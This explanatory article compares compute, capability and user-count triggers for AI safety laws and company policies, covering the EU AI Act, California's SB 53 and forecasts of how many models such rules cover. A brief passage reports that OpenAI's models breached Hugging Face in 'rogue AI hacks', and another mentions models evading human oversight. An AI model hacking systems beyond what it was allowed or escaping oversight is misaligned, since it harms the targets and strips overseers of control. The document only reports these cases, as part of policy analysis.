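# Impact-based and criteria-based triggers for AI safety obligations

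## What is a trigger for an AI safety obligation, and how do the two kinds differ?

AI laws and AI companies' own safety policies impose obligations, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents, or protecting the model from theft. Very few of these obligations apply to everyone who builds or uses AI. A trigger is the condition that makes an obligation apply. A criteria-based trigger depends on a measured property of the technology, such as the amount of computation used to build it or its score on a test. An impact-based trigger depends on the expected harm, given who uses the system, where, and for what.

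Suppose forecasters expect gusts of 60 miles an hour over an empty moor at night, and the same gusts over a city in the evening rush. A weather service that warns whenever gusts pass a set speed would give both places the same warning, while one that warns according to the damage and disruption it expects would warn the city and probably not the moor. *WMO Guidelines on Multi-hazard Impact-based Forecast and Warning Services* (Fleming, Rogers and colleagues, 2015), a World Meteorological Organization handbook, gives almost the same example. It also describes the St Jude's storm of October 2013, when the Met Office, Britain's weather service, mapped the risk of vehicles overturning on the country's roads. The places with the highest risk were not the places where it expected the highest winds.

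Disaster researchers would call the gust, which the moor and the city share, a hazard, meaning something that threatens harm. The two places differ in exposure and vulnerability. Exposure means who or what the hazard can reach, such as commuters on a bridge or a crane above a building site. Vulnerability means how easily they come to harm once it reaches them. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017), a glossary entry from the United Nations disaster-reduction office, lists physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that can contribute to it. People can be exposed to a hazard without being very vulnerable to it. Fleming and colleagues give the example of a household on a floodplain with enough money to alter its building and its habits, so that a flood can reach it without doing much damage. But nobody is vulnerable to a flood that cannot reach them. Risk, the probability and severity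 of harm, depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability together, while a wind-speed rule takes account of the hazard alone.

The same contrast appears with a single AI model, a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions, classifications or text. Suppose one customer uses a model to draft birthday verse, and a hospital builds the same model into software that sorts arriving patients by urgency. These are two AI systems, because an AI system is a model together with the other components that make it usable, such as a chat window. The model took the same computation to build and has the same test scores in both cases, so a trigger based only on those properties applies to both systems or to neither. Yet when the model makes an error, the first customer gets a bad line of verse, while a patient with chest pain may wait behind someone with a sprained ankle. The hazard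 is much the same in both systems, an error in the output, but the consequences depend on whom the error reaches, how ill they are, and whether a nurse checks the ranking before anyone acts on it.

Lawmakers have written this difference into the European Union's AI Act. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes systems for emergency patient triage but not systems for writing poetry. Two tools that look nearly identical can be classified differently. The European Commission gives the example of software that sends people personal invitations to preventive screening, such as mammograms. If the software also evaluates whether a person is eligible for the screening, it counts as high-risk. If it only identifies people who need preventive care, it falls outside that entry on the list, subject to a condition about how the health service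 uses the results. The duties for listed systems may not apply yet, because in 2026 the European Union deferred the dates for high-risk systems, a change explained in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*.

(One caution about words. In writing on AI, "vulnerability" more often means a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. For triggers, the disaster researchers' meaning is the useful one.)

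### Thresholds and what they measure

The triage entry contains no number, but many triggers do, and a trigger with a number is a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value. The obligation applies when the quantity, *x*, exceeds the value, *T*. Thresholds are very common in other fields of law. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra supervision from the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties.

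Choosing *x* and choosing *T* are separate decisions, and people who object to a threshold often object to only one of them. The dispute between criteria-based and impact-based triggers is mainly about *x*. Any choice of *T* is somewhat arbitrary, since most risks rise gradually and a threshold has to be set at one point. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on an earlier version of the California report in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare the threshold to a speed limit, which governments set even though little changes between 65 and 66 miles an hour.

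The most common *x* in AI law has been training compute. During training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, in response to data. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, that this takes. Each is a piece of arithmetic on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. The EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and an American executive order, since rescinded, had one of 10<sup>26</sup>. A machine performing a billion billion operations every second would need nearly four months to reach the European threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that these rules count the computation used in training and attach no duty to the computation a model uses when people run it.

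Tested ability is the other familiar *x*. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks on which evaluators can compare models. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a law or a company's policy requires more safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes a rough split in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie their own safety frameworks to capability, while regulators have used compute as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure.

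Both quantities serve to pick out frontier models, a term that sources define differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of task). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the term more exactly, as general-purpose models and systems whose results across a wide range of benchmarks are at most a year behind the best. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, but sets no compute figure, arguing that the boundary moves with the technology and with the tools and permissions people give a model.

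The two definitions that mention a year define the frontier by rank, so a model can drop out of the class when better ones arrive, even if it hasn't changed. But a model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train will always be above a threshold set at that number. A compute threshold that matches the frontier in one year will therefore also cover older and weaker models a few years later, unless somebody revises it.

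### A scale from compute to consequences

The two kinds of trigger are ends of a scale, much of which Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Training compute is furthest from harm. Koessler and colleagues consider it a very imperfect proxy for risk, though developers can measure it easily and forecast it early. Capability is closer, because a model that cannot help anyone make a toxin will not contribute to a poisoning in that way. But capability leaves out how many malicious people have access, how able they are, and how well society has prepared. A threshold on risk itself is at the other end, and limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues consider such a threshold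 ideal for AI in theory but too unreliable to determine decisions in practice, because nobody can yet estimate the risks from AI well enough.

The number of users falls between capability and assessed consequences as a trigger, and it most often causes confusion. Like a compute threshold, a user threshold is a numerical criterion. For example, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. But a user count measures the model's reach and serves as a proxy for impact. UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) lists the number of people in an area as one way to measure exposure, and a user count is a roughly equivalent measure for AI. Some weather warnings are a similar hybrid. Fleming and colleagues describe warnings that use a lower rainfall threshold during rush hour, when the roads are full.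 The forecaster still compares rainfall with a set value, but that value depends on how many people are likely to be exposed.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, argues for using a model's reach as a stand-in for its impact. A model need not be especially capable to do harm at scale. A politically biased chatbot of middling ability may have only a slight effect on each person, but across millions of users it could shift public debate. A capability threshold would miss such a model.

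Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly, by giving it inputs. They exclude people who merely receive an automated decision, since counting everyone affected by AI output would bring in practically every internet user. In the hospital example, this definition counts the nurses at the keyboard but not the patients in the queue. A verse app with a million users would rank far above a triage system with forty. Röttger and colleagues recognise that use in critical settings such as healthcare can create risk of its own, but they leave it outside their study. A user count therefore measures part of exposure and almost nothing about vulnerability. Assessing vulnerability requires looking at the use itself, either by listing dangerous uses in advance, as the AI Act does with triage, or by assessing the consequences case by case.

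Bommasani and colleagues divide thresholds a little differently, into four families according to what the quantity describes.

| Family | Example for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | US businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs |
| Cost | Computation needed to develop the model | US plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, depending on the type of plant |
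| Model | Score on a benchmark for finding software flaws | US children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly users in the EU get closer scrutiny |

Cost and model thresholds are criteria-based, and impact thresholds are impact-based. Developer thresholds don't fit neatly into either kind, because a firm's size is neither a property of its technology nor a measure of harm. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic developer thresholds for AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a very influential model. A rule based on headcount could miss such a firm while covering a large manufacturer that is only trying AI out.

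Their general advice is to choose a trigger that suits the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, headcount or revenue may be the right quantity to use. If they want to stop the misuse of a particular ability, they should test for that ability, and if they fear large-scale disruption, they should measure impact.

### Three practical tests

A quantity may match a rule's purpose perfectly and still be useless as a trigger. Bommasani and colleagues single out three practical considerations.

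Determination time is the earliest point at which anyone can know whether the trigger is met. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and often does so for its own budget. Test results are available only once the model is finished, and actual impact can be observed only once people use it. Determination time therefore limits which obligations a trigger can activate. If a developer learns only after release that a rule covers its model, it is too late to require careful handling of the training data. Advance estimates can reduce this problem, but the obligation then depends on a forecast.

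Measurability concerns how hard the quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. Fairly authoritative methods exist for counting compute, but Bommasani and colleagues treat it as an open question which tests of dangerous abilities deserve trust.

A trigger is externally verifiable if someone outside the company can check whether it has been met. Outsiders can sometimes rerun a test, and a data centre operator may be able to confirm how much computation a customer used. But according to Röttger and colleagues, third parties can hardly reconstruct a model's user numbers, though its host can count them fairly easily. With an open model, which anyone may download, even the developer may not know the number. If a company alone decides whether a rule covers it, it will be tempted to decide that the rule does not. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier AI policy in New York as a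 warning that such a rule may have little effect.

Together, these tests favour the compute end of the scale, while closeness to harm favours the other end. Most of the disagreement over triggers comes from this conflict. Arnold and Bernardo wanted the California report to discuss four more considerations: how closely the quantity tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how clearly a company can tell whether the rule covers it, and how well the trigger keeps up with change. They rate compute well on evasion and clarity, but think it tracks risk less closely and adapts less readily than direct measures of capability or risk. They still prefer compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests.

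### Misses and false alarms

A trigger can fail by catching a harmless case, which is a false alarm, or by failing to catch a harmful one, which is a miss. A wind warning for the empty moor is a false alarm, while gusts just under the set speed that blow a lorry off a crowded bridge are a miss. Under a compute threshold, a very large model that people use only to write poetry would be a false alarm, and a small model that sorts patients badly would be a miss. Arnold and Bernardo call these errors overinclusion and underinclusion, and they note that a single threshold can come to make both at once.

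Suppose, for illustration, that 200 models are in use and 10 of them would cause serious harm without safeguards. A threshold catches 30 models, including 6 of the harmful ones, so it produces 4 misses and 24 false alarms. If the regulator lowers the threshold until it catches 70 models, including 8 of the harmful ones, misses fall to 2 and false alarms rise to 62. Raising the threshold would have the opposite effect. As long as the regulator measures the same quantity, moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only at the risk of increasing the other. To reduce both, the regulator has to measure something that better separates harmful models from harmless ones, or add a second condition. Triggers closer to the impact end of the scale are attractive for this reason. Whether they work depends on how well anyone can assess the impact, because a poor forecast of harm also produces misses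 and false alarms.

The comparison with weather is limited because weather warnings don't require anyone to act. The World Meteorological Organization's *Communicating for Life-saving Action* describes impact-based warnings as public messages about the exposure and vulnerability of people in harm's way. A commuter who has read one is still free to drive, but a developer whose model meets the trigger for an obligation must do what the rule requires, even if it thinks the model is harmless.

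## How well does training compute pick out the models that need oversight?

A good estimate of a language model's training compute is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> ≈ 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

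An outsider who doesn't know *N* or *D* can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran. Heim and Koessler calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that one Nvidia A100, a chip used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in a week at its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a little over five weeks and 10<sup>26</sup> in about a year. Real training takes longer because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

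There is no agreed standard for which computation counts toward a model's training total. In pretraining, the long first stage, a language model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They point out that the research linking compute to performance measured only that stage, and that developers fine-tune the same model many times, often at other companies, so the total would need repeated recalculation. The AI Act's recitals and California's law count both stages, and the recitals also count computation used to generate artificial training data.

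When Heim and Koessler wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to a model's total training compute, so the dispute hardly affected which models crossed a threshold. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Counting post-training compute therefore misses most of the added ability. At the top of that range, a model pretrained with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP could perform like one pretrained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, while its total rose only to perhaps 1.01 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

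### The rules that use compute

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American statute to define the models it covers by a minimum amount of compute, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York's RAISE Act followed soon after, and in mid-2026 Illinois enacted a law based on both. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the think tank AEI, finds that all of them rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

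| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Notify the government, report security measures, share results of tests by simulated attackers | Revoked in 2025 |
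| California, SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP; most duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for a frontier model | Safety framework, transparency, incident reports | Enacted in late 2025 |
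| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Large frontier models, on the pattern of the California and New York laws | Safety framework, transparency, incident reports | Enacted in mid-2026 |
| Anthropic's proposal | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for models from large developers | Would bring more models under regulation | Proposed since June 2026 |

The European compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer may argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission may designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its number of business users.

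California's revenue test is a developer threshold of the kind discussed in the previous section. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of SB 53's requirements apply only when a developer meets both the compute and revenue conditions, which leaves out a start-up with an enormous model as well as a rich company with a small one. When Governor Newsom signed the law in September 2025, outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. According to Inside Global Tech (2025), a large developer must explain in its framework how it protects the weights of unreleased models and how it manages catastrophic risk from using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets round human oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

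KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government may challenge or override some of the state laws, but it also thinks the laws could become a national standard in practice if Congress passes nothing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* names similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is linked to risk in three steps. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, the error in its predictions, and researchers have fitted equations called scaling laws to this relationship. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability. Greater ability increases the potential harm, because malicious users can do more with the model and because more people come to rely on it, which makes its failures more serious.

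*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes compute's relationship with loss as fairly smooth, but its relationship with practical abilities as much less predictable. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models could do almost no arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, when performance jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can show a sudden jump where the underlying skill improved steadily. They may be right, but the jump can still matter in practice because a nearly correct answer is often useless. A regulator who knows a model's compute can therefore guess roughly how good the model will be, but not which dangerous things it will be able to do.

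Compute also does well on the practical tests in the previous section. Heim and Koessler add that it is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms without a separate exemption. Caputo (2025) explains that pretraining in particular suited regulators because it needed scarce chips and a lot of energy, so governments could see which few companies were scaling up. Scaling laws also gave governments a rough idea of what to expect from the next model.

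Heim and Koessler still call compute a crude proxy for ability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would limit its use. In their scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the regulator and test the model, and the results help to decide which safeguards it needs. The regulator may demand some precautions at once, provided it can lift them if they prove unnecessary. Heim and Koessler think the AI Act and the American executive order mostly used compute this way. They also hold that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute at all. The small hospital model that sorts patients badly would fall below a compute threshold, but the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers it separately.

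*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) also defends compute thresholds. A government that waits for proof of harm before making any rule, as opponents of AI regulation often ask, may never get it, because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are hard to study in a laboratory. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments' first rules to aim at producing evidence. A crude trigger is acceptable for that purpose, because a reporting duty that catches a harmless model only results in an unnecessary report, whereas a ban with the same trigger would keep a harmless product off the market.

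### The case against it

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, expects existing compute thresholds to fail. She argues that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too fast for a fixed threshold to keep up with. Her evidence includes a public leaderboard on which small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She attributes such results to cleaner data and better training methods.

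This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Hooker sorts the models by number of parameters, while a threshold counts operations. By the formula above, a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the training data takes the same amount of compute. Some of the small models that outperformed larger ones had simply been trained on more text. This objection doesn't affect her point about methods, which has turned out to be more important.

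She also objects that no government has justified choosing 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> over any other number. Larger models do produce more toxic text and leak more of the private data they have memorised, but both problems appear in models far below either threshold. The thresholds can therefore only be aimed at dangers that nobody has yet observed, and in her view researchers have predicted poorly which abilities appear at which scale. Because the definitions are vague, a developer with an incentive to stay under a threshold will find a way of counting compute that keeps its model there. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the rule of thumb that a measure stops being a good one once people have a reason to manipulate it.

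Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the thresholds' purpose. A threshold needn't measure risk accurately if crossing it leads only to a notification and some tests. This answers part of her case. The tests can correct false alarms, since a regulator can release a model from oversight if it proves harmless, but they can't correct misses, because nobody is obliged to test a model that stays under the threshold. In the previous section's illustration, the lower threshold caught 70 models, 8 of them harmful. Good tests could clear the other 62, but the 2 harmful models below the threshold would remain untested. The dispute therefore depends on how many capable models a compute threshold misses.

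### Too many models or too few

Until recently, the most common worry was that the thresholds would catch too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that as of April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and 2 with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. To forecast the numbers for the end of 2028, they projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and assumed that 40% of it would go to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of the training compute.

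| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028, median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

In the forecast, each year adds more models than the year before. A regulator that staffed an office for 30 models would end up with five times as many. The forecast counts models worldwide, including some that no European or American law would reach, and it leaves out modified versions that might count as new models. It also depends on developers using their growing supply of computation for ever larger training runs.

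Anthropic's figures for 2026 don't fit that expectation. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of ability, took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays his explanation that many recent gains came from better algorithms, not more computation. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a later clarification that the totals include post-training and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the same figure and also credited algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

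Outsiders had expected larger totals. In early 2025 Anthropic told the academic Ethan Mollick, in an exchange that Willison reproduces, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and that future models would be much bigger. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under backslashN's post, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He now guesses that they have roughly 450 billion active parameters (those used to process any given token) and were trained on 60 tokens per active parameter, which the formula converts to about 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The number format may explain part of his earlier error. Chips do arithmetic faster on 8-bit numbers than on more precise 16-bit ones, so an estimate based only on the chips and the hours can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Nesov still thinks that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, took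 more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is not a frontier model, however capable it is. McCandlish reads the law the same way, and he blames reliance on this threshold for SB 53's failure to cover the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also describes this gap. Anthropic expects that the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cover more Claude models than California's does, which implies that at least some of the models California misses were trained with an amount of compute between the two thresholds.

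These figures come only from Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. Other developers may need more compute to reach the same capability, in which case a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would cover their models but miss Anthropic's equally capable ones. It would be strange for a safety rule to exempt a developer from oversight because it trains efficiently.

### Algorithmic efficiency

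Researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which means they use better data, model designs and training procedures to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed fell threefold every year, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train would take 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later and about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> after two years. Shortly after that, a developer could train an equally capable model without crossing even the European threshold.

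Nobody knows precisely how fast better algorithms are reducing the compute needed to reach a given ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites older research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. Nesov guesses about threefold for the methods that became available during 2026. Other recent estimates are far higher, up to sixtyfold a year for matching an ability that someone else has already reached, but they vary widely and depend heavily on the method used. The difference matters to a regulator because, at 2.5-fold a year, the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations in two and a half years, while at sixtyfold the same drop takes about seven months.

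The rate could also rise. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Scaling laws can't solve this problem for the threshold, because each law describes a particular set of methods. Researchers can fit new laws to new methods, but a threshold in a statute stays the same until legislators amend it.

An alternative is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. Their median forecast was 14 to 16 newly covered models a year from 2025 to 2028, with almost no growth and a 90% range of 6 to 35. Hooker prefers a similar threshold, which would adjust each year to a fixed percentile of the models released and use an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

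A relative threshold keeps a regulator's list of models from growing too long by letting the covered level of ability rise. The table below compares three thresholds that all start at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It assumes that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler report for the recent past, and that efficiency improves threefold a year. The last column expresses the ability of a model just under each threshold as the compute needed to train it at the start.

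| Kind of threshold | Threshold after two years | Ability just under it, in starting-year compute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10<sup>26</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Relative to the largest run | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Lowered to match efficiency | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |

Under the relative threshold, a model can be exempt from all duties even if it is far more capable than models that needed oversight two years earlier. That makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, for example because defenders haven't had time to prepare. But an ability such as helping a novice make a toxin is just as dangerous when better models exist, so a relative threshold makes little sense for it. Only the falling threshold stays tied to the same level of ability, and it would cover more and more models, many of them from small developers.

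A relative threshold is also hard to apply, because someone has to know the size of the largest training run, and AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a downside.

### Computation after training

None of the rules in the table covers the computation used to run a model (inference). Developers can use more of it to make a model more capable, by letting the model reason at length before it answers or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt.

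Suppose a model finds a working attack on a piece of software in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell when one has worked, the probability of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. A test that allowed only one attempt would have made the same model, with the same training compute, look nearly harmless. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability requiring 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that uses more computation when it runs. Such a model would fall below even the European threshold. The paper also cites ways to stay under a threshold during development, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. A rule that counts every stage of training can catch some of these, but it can't catch run-time computation, which isn't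 part of training.

Adding run-time computation to the total would not fix this, because neither the compute used for a single task nor the sum across all users would identify dangerous use. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters uses about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP on a 500-token answer. A difficult task with five million tokens of reasoning takes 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, which is still only a ten-millionth of the European threshold. Inference across all users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, but that sum mostly reflects the model's popularity.

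Much of a developer's spending on computation goes to work outside any one training run. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Yet most of its models stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The money not spent on training those models goes to serving customers, experiments and other work that a per-model threshold doesn't count. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

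### Lowering, updating or narrowing the threshold

The simplest way to cover the models that the compute threshold misses is to lower it. Anthropic described 10<sup>26</sup> as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers, although it expects the change to affect itself more than most competitors. By Kumar and Manning's figures, lowering the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> would have covered 15 times as many models in April 2025, but would cover only about twice as many by the end of 2028. A revenue test would exempt most small firms. However, if efficiency triples each year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about two years of progress, and SB 53 is already more than a year old.

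The threshold would therefore have to keep changing. Opponents of SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, made this point about its 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they feared that a fixed threshold would end up covering routine work while missing efficient small models. SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review developments every year, starting in 2027. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the review as a safeguard against covering too many developers as computing gets cheaper. After McCandlish's disclosure, the department will also have to consider whether the law covers too few. In Europe, officials can raise or lower the threshold.

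It isn't obvious whether regulators should raise or lower the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler see algorithmic efficiency as a reason to lower it. They would raise it if experience showed that the covered models posed little risk, or if the duties began to fall on developers who could hardly afford them. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand them, which training compute doesn't measure. A yearly review could keep up with a threefold change in efficiency but would struggle to keep up with a sixtyfold one.

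Heim and Koessler would leave the threshold crude and make little depend on it. They suggest pairing compute with capability tests, to catch the most capable models, or with user numbers, to catch the most widely used. McCandlish likewise wants rules to account for what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to make. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

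A filter of this kind should have a low threshold, because a false alarm only requires the developer to file a notification and run a round of tests, while a miss leaves a dangerous model with no compulsory tests. On the 2026 evidence, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is too high. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is more defensible for now, at least for large developers, who can afford the tests and in many cases run them anyway.

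## Do benchmark scores and other capability measures make better triggers?

A trigger based on what a model can do could cover the Claude models that fall below California's compute threshold, and nobody would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. But ability is hard to measure. A law or a company policy can use a score on a public benchmark, a test for one dangerous ability, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its first training stage.

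### A fixed score on a benchmark

To use a benchmark as a trigger, a regulator has to choose a test and a score. Suppose a law had chosen 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people could solve all of its environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. The law would have covered no model at that point, but in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

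That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). So whether Astra is above the 80% line depends on how the evaluator runs the test. Choosing a different line doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A 75% line on that setup would cover Fable and exempt Astra, although Astra can solve the whole test under other conditions.

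A law would therefore have to specify the test setup (the instructions, tools, number of attempts and time allowed) as well as the score. It could require one standard setup for everyone, which makes scores comparable but underrates models that perform best with other tools. Or it could count the highest score that anyone obtains with any setup. The second choice makes more sense for a safety obligation, because an attacker can pick whatever setup works. But it leaves developers unsure whether they are covered, since an outsider may find a better setup months after release. It also gives developers who want to stay below the threshold a reason not to look for better setups.

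A fixed score also becomes outdated as models improve. No model could reach the 80% threshold in March, but once other developers catch up, it will cover every leading model and then the cheaper ones. That would be acceptable if models became dangerous at 80%, but a score on unfamiliar puzzles doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous. Once models reach 100%, the test also can't measure further progress.

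Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks on one scale, so researchers can add harder tests as models master the old ones. Scores still depend on how each model is set up for testing. On Anthropic's internal version of the index, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 177.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the public one. A one-point gap under those conditions doesn't justify regulating one model and exempting the other.

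### Definitions relative to the best models

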